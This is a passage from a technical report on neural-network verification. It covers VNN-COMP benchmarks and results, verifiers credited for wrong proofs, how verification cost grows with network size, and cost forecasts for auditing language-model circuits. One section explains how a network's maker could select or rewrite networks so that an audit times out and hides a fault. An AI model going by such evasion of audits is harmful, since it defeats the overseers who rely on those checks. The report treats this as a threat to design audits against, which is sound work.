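The top three tools solved formulas of every size in the set. The table gives only totals for the other tools, so it does not show at what size they began to fail. PyRAT refuted every false property but proved fewer than a fifth of the true ones. Refuting a property requires only one satisfying assignment.

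A network built from a hardness proof can still be easy to verify. Random 3-SAT formulas tend to be hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and with far fewer clauses, a satisfying assignment is usually easy to find. A fully connected network encoding a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses would have about 65,000 parameters, but the largest in the benchmark has about 35,000. The benchmark's formulas near the hardest ratio can therefore have at most about 73 variables, and dedicated SAT solvers solve random formulas of that size very quickly.

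The need for known answers also limits how hard the formulas can be, since someone must either solve each formula in advance or build it around a known solution. The hardness theorems describe how the work grows with size, so three perfect scores on small formulas do not contradict them. Larger formulas near the hardest ratio would better test how verifiers perform on instances that are hard for every known method.

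### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes the largest of several minimums of affine functions, for example

max(min(g1, g2), min(g2, g3)),

where each g is affine. James Ferlez generated such networks at random, with two inputs, 8 to 64 affine functions and an equal number of minimums. He made 30 networks of each of eight sizes, but only 32 of the 240 fit into the competition's time budget. Each query compares the output on a square with a random threshold.

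Faster special-purpose verification algorithms exist for these networks, and Ferlez proposed the benchmark to compare those algorithms with general verifiers. General verifiers did well in 2025, when five of the seven tools solved all 32 queries. One of those five was SobolBox, whose claimed proofs are not sound. The other two tools, nnenum and NNV, found all 17 counterexamples, but nnenum proved only one of the 15 true properties and NNV proved none.

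Lattice networks in this benchmark have up to 67 million parameters, mostly because rewriting them as ordinary fully connected networks adds many zero weights. But they have only two inputs, and at every point the output equals one of at most 64 affine functions. A verifier's success on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a trained network with the same number of parameters.

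### Hidden counterexamples and wrong proofs

The competition does not check proofs, so a faulty tool can get credit for a false proof. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to catch such errors. They trained its networks so that the properties to be verified have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

In the 2025 version, all 50 properties were false. α,β-CROWN, the proposers' own tool, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples but also reported 12 properties as proved, while CORA reported 18 as proved and found no counterexamples. According to the designers, all 30 of these reported proofs were wrong, yet both tools received full points for them under the main scoring rule.

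The reason seems to be rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so it may violate the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore also scored the competition with a tolerance of 0.000001. The number of incorrect answers then rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and by 18 for CORA.

It also rose by 19 for NNV. On CIFAR-100, NNV had reported 190 proofs among 200 queries, and α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples in the same set, so the two tools must have given contradictory answers on at least 19 queries. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. A count of solved queries can thus include answers that are not exact, and the time a tool took to reach those answers doesn't measure how long exact verification takes.

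### The 2026 competition

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Thirteen tools entered, almost twice as many as the year before. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 queries.

Most of this growth came from the vote, which moved seven benchmarks up from the extended track, including ViT, lsnc and the networks that ReluSplitter had made harder to verify. Only the benchmark of certified networks was entirely new to the regular track.

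The extended track gained four benchmarks that use VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for writing properties. It allows a query to involve several networks or several runs of the same network, which the old format could not express directly. Two of the new benchmarks are variants of ACAS Xu, labelled "monotonic" and "isomorphic", with 50 queries each. Comparisons between two inputs or two networks matter for audits, and these benchmarks begin to cover them, although so far only with very small networks.

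The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the query's input conditions exactly. If the network's output misses the query's output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers to the same query.

α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries in the regular track, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. NNV's claimed proofs on CIFAR-100 fell from 190 to 93.

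Comparing the two years does not show how much verifiers improved. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 queries in the first year and 160 in the second, but the number of counterexamples it found also changed, so the queries were probably not the same. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### When the maker benefits from a timeout

People submit networks to the competition because they want verifiers to succeed on them or to improve. Even people who design deliberately difficult benchmarks publish how they built them. In an audit, however, a network's maker may benefit if the verifier never finishes, for example because a completed check would reveal a fault.

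An average over volunteered networks does not apply to such a maker. Suppose that 5% of the networks someone could train for a task are too expensive to verify. A network picked at random then has a 5% chance of being too expensive. If the maker trains 50 networks independently and submits the one on which a verifier takes longest, the chance rises to

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

All 50 could be equally accurate, so their accuracy would not reveal the selection. The maker could also change a finished network directly. Li and Nguyen found in experiments that rewriting a network can slow verification without changing any output.

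More benchmarks of the same kind would estimate the 5% more precisely but would not limit what the maker can do with it. A guarantee would need a bound on the computation needed to verify every network the maker is allowed to submit. That would require restricting the networks in advance, for instance to those with very few inputs or few unstable neurons.

An auditor could also treat every undecided query as a failure. A maker who wants approval would then have a reason to train a network that is easy to verify, as many of the competition's proposers do. However, some sound networks would fail under this rule.

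## How cost grows with size and what can be extrapolated

An auditor who needs to estimate how long a large network will take to verify may have measurements only for small ones. Fitting a curve to verification time against network size and extending it to the large network works only if the chosen measure of size determines the time and the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range. The estimate also has to include the slowest queries, which the audit must finish but published averages often leave out.

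### Solved shares from 13,000 to 138 million parameters

The competition reports do not plot running time against network size, but they list the share of queries that each tool solved within the time limit. The table gives the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues published for five benchmarks. The inputs column shows the organisers' figures for the effective number of inputs.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
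|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 (100%) | 185 (99.5%) |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 83 (41.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 (64.5%) | 86 (43%) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 103 (51.5%) |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 (100%) | 14 (78%) |

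The limit for VGG-16 follows from a budget of six hours for 18 queries.

α,β-CROWN solved everything on both the smallest and the largest networks. Its lowest share was on ViT, whose networks are the second smallest. ViT contains softmax, which no case split makes linear, and the designers of the three middle benchmarks removed the easy proofs. These differences may well affect the shares more than size does.

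How verification scales with network size also depends on the tool. CORA solved 98% of the ACAS Xu queries but only 5% of those on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on TinyImageNet. From CORA's results alone, one would conclude that verification breaks down somewhere below 4 million parameters.

Other benchmarks fit a curve of cost against size even less well. The cGAN benchmark uses image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 of its queries. The organisers list lsnc, the benchmark of neural controllers, at only 275 parameters, but its proofs took about 3.5 million boxes each without clipping.

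The share of instances solved within a time limit also gives only one point of the cost distribution. On CIFAR-100, it shows that α,β-CROWN's median time was below 100 seconds and its 90th percentile was above that, but not how far above.

### What the parameters of VGG-16 count

Stanley Bak proposed VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, as a benchmark to test verifiers on larger networks. Its parameter count does not indicate how many neurons a verifier might have to split. About 103 million of its 138 million parameters belong to a single fully connected layer with 4,096 ReLUs. Together, the first two convolutional layers have 6.4 million ReLUs but fewer than 39,000 parameters, because they apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

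The cost also depends on how much of the image can change. Some queries in the benchmark change a single pixel, and others change all 150,528 input values. The first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so changing one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. In the second layer, the change reaches at most 25 positions, or 1,600 neurons. The other neurons in these two layers, more than 6 million in total, keep a fixed value, so they are stable and the verifier never has to split them. The change spreads further in later layers.

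α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties and refuted the other. The published totals do not separate the one-pixel queries from those that change the whole image, and the benchmark's description does not say how far each pixel may move. The result is therefore good evidence that α,β-CROWN can load and bound a network of this size. As a point on a curve of cost against parameters, it means very little.

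### Networks that differ mainly in width

A better test would vary only the network's size. The benchmark of certified networks comes close, because it includes a standard and a wide version of the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. Ladner and colleagues report more than twice as many timeouts for the wide version as for the standard one on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and 70% more on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the two versions had almost the same number of timeouts.

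The effect of width therefore depends on the task. Two widths are too few to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth. The wide networks were also trained separately, which changes the margins and the share of unstable neurons along with the width.

Li and Nguyen's control networks for ReluSplitter avoid this problem, since they add only neurons that are always on. Verifiers were usually about as fast on them as on the originals, so size alone seems to add little verification time if the extra neurons are stable.

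The competition has no comparison this clean for depth. The two CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, but they also differ in width, and the results combine the two networks. The two ViT networks differ in patch size and training as well as depth.

### ACAS Xu since 2017

ACAS Xu has the longest record of any benchmark in the competition. Its networks have 300 ReLUs each, and the competition still uses the ten original properties, so faster runs reflect better tools or better machines. Reluplex's original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 queries, taking at most 116 seconds per query, whereas Reluplex's longest proof took over 1,500 times as long.

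nnenum provides the clearest evidence for better algorithms because it ran without a graphics processor. Its rented machine had 64 virtual processors. Even if nnenum had used all of them for the full 116 seconds, this would amount to about two processor-hours, while Reluplex's longest proof took at least 50. The remaining factor of about 24 is probably more than individual processors gained in speed between 2017 and 2025.

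For α,β-CROWN, the effects of hardware and algorithms are harder to separate. It examined roughly 26,000 boxes per second, compared with four splits per second for Reluplex, but it did not examine fewer cases. Its proofs averaged 52,000 boxes without clipping, while Reluplex's proofs of property 1 averaged 37,000 splits. Part of the speedup comes from bound propagation, which needs less computation per case than Reluplex's simplex method, and part comes from the graphics processor. Clipping cut the average time by about another 40%, a purely algorithmic gain.

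*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and the next two competition reports list the same three types of rented machine, but teams can switch between them. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 and with one in 2026, so any improvement in its 2026 results may come from the machine as well as the software.

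Verifiers have become faster on the ACAS Xu networks, but these have only five inputs, and tool developers have been able to study them for nine years. How much a similar speed-up would help on a larger network depends on how verification time grows with network size.

### Two curves through the same three points

A few measurements on small queries can settle little about how cost grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier needs 4 nodes for a query with 20 unstable neurons, 16 nodes for 40 and 64 nodes for 60. The formula 2^(U/10), where U is the number of unstable neurons, fits all three points exactly. Under this formula, the cost doubles with every ten additional unstable neurons.

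The power law 4·(U/20)^2.52 also fits well. It matches the first and last points and gives 23 nodes instead of 16 at the middle point, within a factor of 1.5. Under this law, doubling the number of unstable neurons always multiplies the number of nodes by about 5.7.

| Unstable neurons | Nodes by 2^(U/10) | Nodes by the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 23 |
| 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 230 |
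| 200 | 1 million | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 10^30 | 80,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^301 | 3 × 10^7 |

At one millisecond per node, a query with 10,000 unstable neurons would take about eight hours under the power law and about 10^290 years under the exponential one. More precise measurements between 20 and 60 unstable neurons would help tell the two laws apart only if running times followed a very regular pattern. In practice, running times for queries on the same network can differ by a factor of thousands, which would easily hide a misfit by a factor of 1.5.

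A test at 200 unstable neurons would be much more useful, since the two laws' predictions differ there by a factor of almost 800. Even an unfinished run would help, because the power law predicts only 1,300 nodes and would look very doubtful if the verifier reached 100,000 without finishing.

How much a faster verifier helps also depends on the growth law. In the same time, a verifier that is 1,000 times as fast can handle about 100 more unstable neurons under the exponential law, or about 15 times as many under the power law. The speed-up on ACAS Xu could therefore mean a small or a very large gain on bigger networks.

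Exponential and power-law extrapolations can both greatly overestimate the measured cost. Verifying two of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST classifiers took an average of 1.9 nodes for the one with 121 unstable neurons and 750 nodes for the one with 546. Extending an exponential through these points to the 1,906 unstable neurons of their CIFAR-10 residual network gives about 10^11 nodes, and a power law gives about 100,000. The measured mean was 41. The networks differ in dataset, architecture and training, so this is not a fair test of either law. But an auditor who extends a curve from small image classifiers to a language model would be extrapolating across much larger differences of the same kind.

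### Timeouts and the slowest queries

The examples so far treat the cost at each size as a single number. An actual audit consists of many queries, and a few of them can take most of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit has 1,000 queries:

- 900 take 1 second each;
- 90 take 100 seconds each;
- 9 take 10,000 seconds each;
- 1 takes a million seconds.

The median query takes 1 second, but the mean is about 1,100 seconds. The whole audit takes almost 13 days, and a single query accounts for 91% of that time.

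Now suppose the experimenter stops every run after 1,000 seconds, which censors ten of them. Counting each of the ten as 1,000 seconds lowers the mean to about 20 seconds, and leaving them out lowers it to 10. The median is still 1 second. The experimenter could not tell from any of these figures that finishing the audit would take 13 days. Doubling the time limit would not help, because no more queries would finish.

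Censored runs still show what share of the queries exceeds the limit, and an experimenter can compare this share across network sizes. Estimating how far those queries exceed the limit requires an assumption about the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the most demanding queries.

In the runs on the certified networks, the 5% that timed out used more than half of the total time, unless the completed runs took more than about 52 seconds on average.

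Even a low timeout rate is a problem for a large audit. If an audit consisted of 1,000 independent queries with a timeout rate of 0.3%, as for the CIFAR-10 residual network, about three of them would time out on average, and the chance that all of them finished would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 5%.

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values remain fairly likely compared with typical ones. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a tail for statistical tests of how a network computes. One test case is integrated information, a quantity that a theory of consciousness assigns to a system. It can jump when the network's parameters cross certain boundaries. Near such a boundary, the number of trials needed to establish that the quantity exceeds a threshold grows as 1/h², where h is the distance to the boundary, even if the quantity is far above the threshold.

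If networks are spread evenly around the boundary, the probability that h is below some small value is proportional to that value. A cost above u requires h to be below about 1/√u, so the probability of such a cost falls only as 1/√u. Among 6,000 simulated networks, the 99th percentile of the cost was 880 times the median.

With a tail like this, the time an audit takes grows faster than its number of queries. The slowest of n queries takes a time u that only about one query in n exceeds, so 1/√u is about 1/n, and u grows as n². In an audit with ten times as many queries, the slowest query would take about 100 times as long. The mean time per query would also keep rising with audit size, because the distribution has no finite mean. This law concerns statistical tests, and the published node counts are too sparse to show whether branch and bound has a similar tail.

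### How far away a language model is

Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model that Alibaba released in 2024, has 7.6 billion parameters. Its published configuration lists 28 layers with 18,944 feedforward hidden units each, which makes about 530,000 for every token of text. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, and Qwen2.5-7B has about that many hidden units for a text of 26 tokens. Some later open-weight models are far larger.

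By this count, a short text is within the range of networks that verifiers have already handled, but only unstable units require case splits. If 1.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden units were unstable, as in the CIFAR-10 residual network, it would have about 9,400 unstable units per token, close to the last row of the invented table. With 1,000 tokens, it would have over 9 million, almost 5,000 times as many as the residual network.

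The 1.8% is an average over queries that cover a tiny box around one image. A useful query about a language model would probably cover a much larger input set, which would make more units unstable. The language model's units also use a smooth function instead of max(0, z), so the number of unstable units is at best a rough measure of how hard such a query is to verify. The measured curves for small ReLU networks are therefore a poor basis for extrapolating to a language model, even before accounting for attention.

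### A cost forecast for billion-parameter models

He and colleagues forecast the cost of auditing language models, and their forecasts were mostly right. Their claims are about circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task inside a network. Here the components are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text.

To test a set of heads, He and colleagues run the model on two prompts with different correct answers. They then replace the heads' outputs on one prompt with their outputs on the other. The trial succeeds if the model scores the other prompt's answer above the original one. A typical claim is that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

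He and colleagues audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. For each combination of model and task, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot experiment estimated their success rates. Before the audit, they registered the claims, the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of trials. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. The ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results, so they were somewhat wider than necessary.

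The forecasts worked because the cost follows from a known mechanism. Suppose that a set of heads has a true success rate p and the claim is that p exceeds 0.9. The information that one trial provides against the closest false alternative is

D = p·ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/0.1).

With an error probability of at most α, a test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. For α = 0.05, this gives:

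| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.92 | 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 5,230 |

Reducing the gap from two percentage points to one requires about four times as many trials. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a larger model with the same success rate does not need more trials, although each one takes longer to run.

He and colleagues also checked the inverse-square law before relying on it. They used small recurrent networks and six GPT-2-family models, for which they could calculate the exact success rates of all candidate sets. When they varied the gap, the cost followed the law over nearly eight orders of magnitude, within a factor of 3.5 to 19 of the theoretical minimum.

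These certificates fall short of exact verification because they concern the average success rate over randomly drawn prompts. A certified set of heads may fail on up to 10% of those prompts, including one that an attacker chooses, and the test may accept a false claim with a probability of up to 5%. An exact verifier must cover every input in the set with no chance of error. Its cost depends on the search tree, to which the formula for D does not apply.

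Each forecast was based on a pilot experiment with the same model that He and colleagues later audited, so the forecasts also did not extrapolate from small models to large ones.

### Forecasting the size of a search tree

A pilot on the target network is also possible for exact verification. In 1975, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described a way to estimate the size of a search tree without completing the search. Applied to branch and bound, the program follows one random path from the root and picks either half of each split with equal probability. If the path ends after k splits, the estimate is

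1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k.

In the five-node search from the unit-square example, half of the random paths end after one split and give an estimate of 3 nodes, while the other half end after two splits and give an estimate of 7. The average estimate is 5, which is the true size.

The estimate is correct on average over all random paths if the splits in one branch do not depend on what happens in another. Verifiers that reuse information from closed branches violate this condition. Heavy tails can also make the estimate inaccurate. If one rare branch contains most of the tree, nearly all the random paths miss it, and the estimate is usually far too low. On a very large network, the paths may be too long to finish.

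Without a reliable pilot, extrapolating from smaller networks requires a mechanism that explains the growth. The simplified example with 40 unstable neurons and a fixed relaxation error per neuron had such a mechanism, because the margin determined the number of splits. A theory for trained networks would have to predict how the number of unstable neurons, the relaxation error and the margin change with width and depth. Researchers could then test each prediction separately instead of only fitting the final running times.

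They would also need a series of networks with the same architecture, training method and type of query, for example at one, two, four, eight and sixteen times the original width. After measuring the first three, they would publish a prediction for the fourth before running it. The prediction should include the share of timeouts as well as the median, because an audit could fail to finish even if the median forecast was right. If the prediction held, they could go on to the fifth. Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation platform so that other groups can run it on their own servers, which would make such a series easier to repeat.

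Each successful prediction would justify extrapolating somewhat further, but only for networks in the same series. A new training method could change how verification time grows with network size, and so could a developer who wants the audit to time out.
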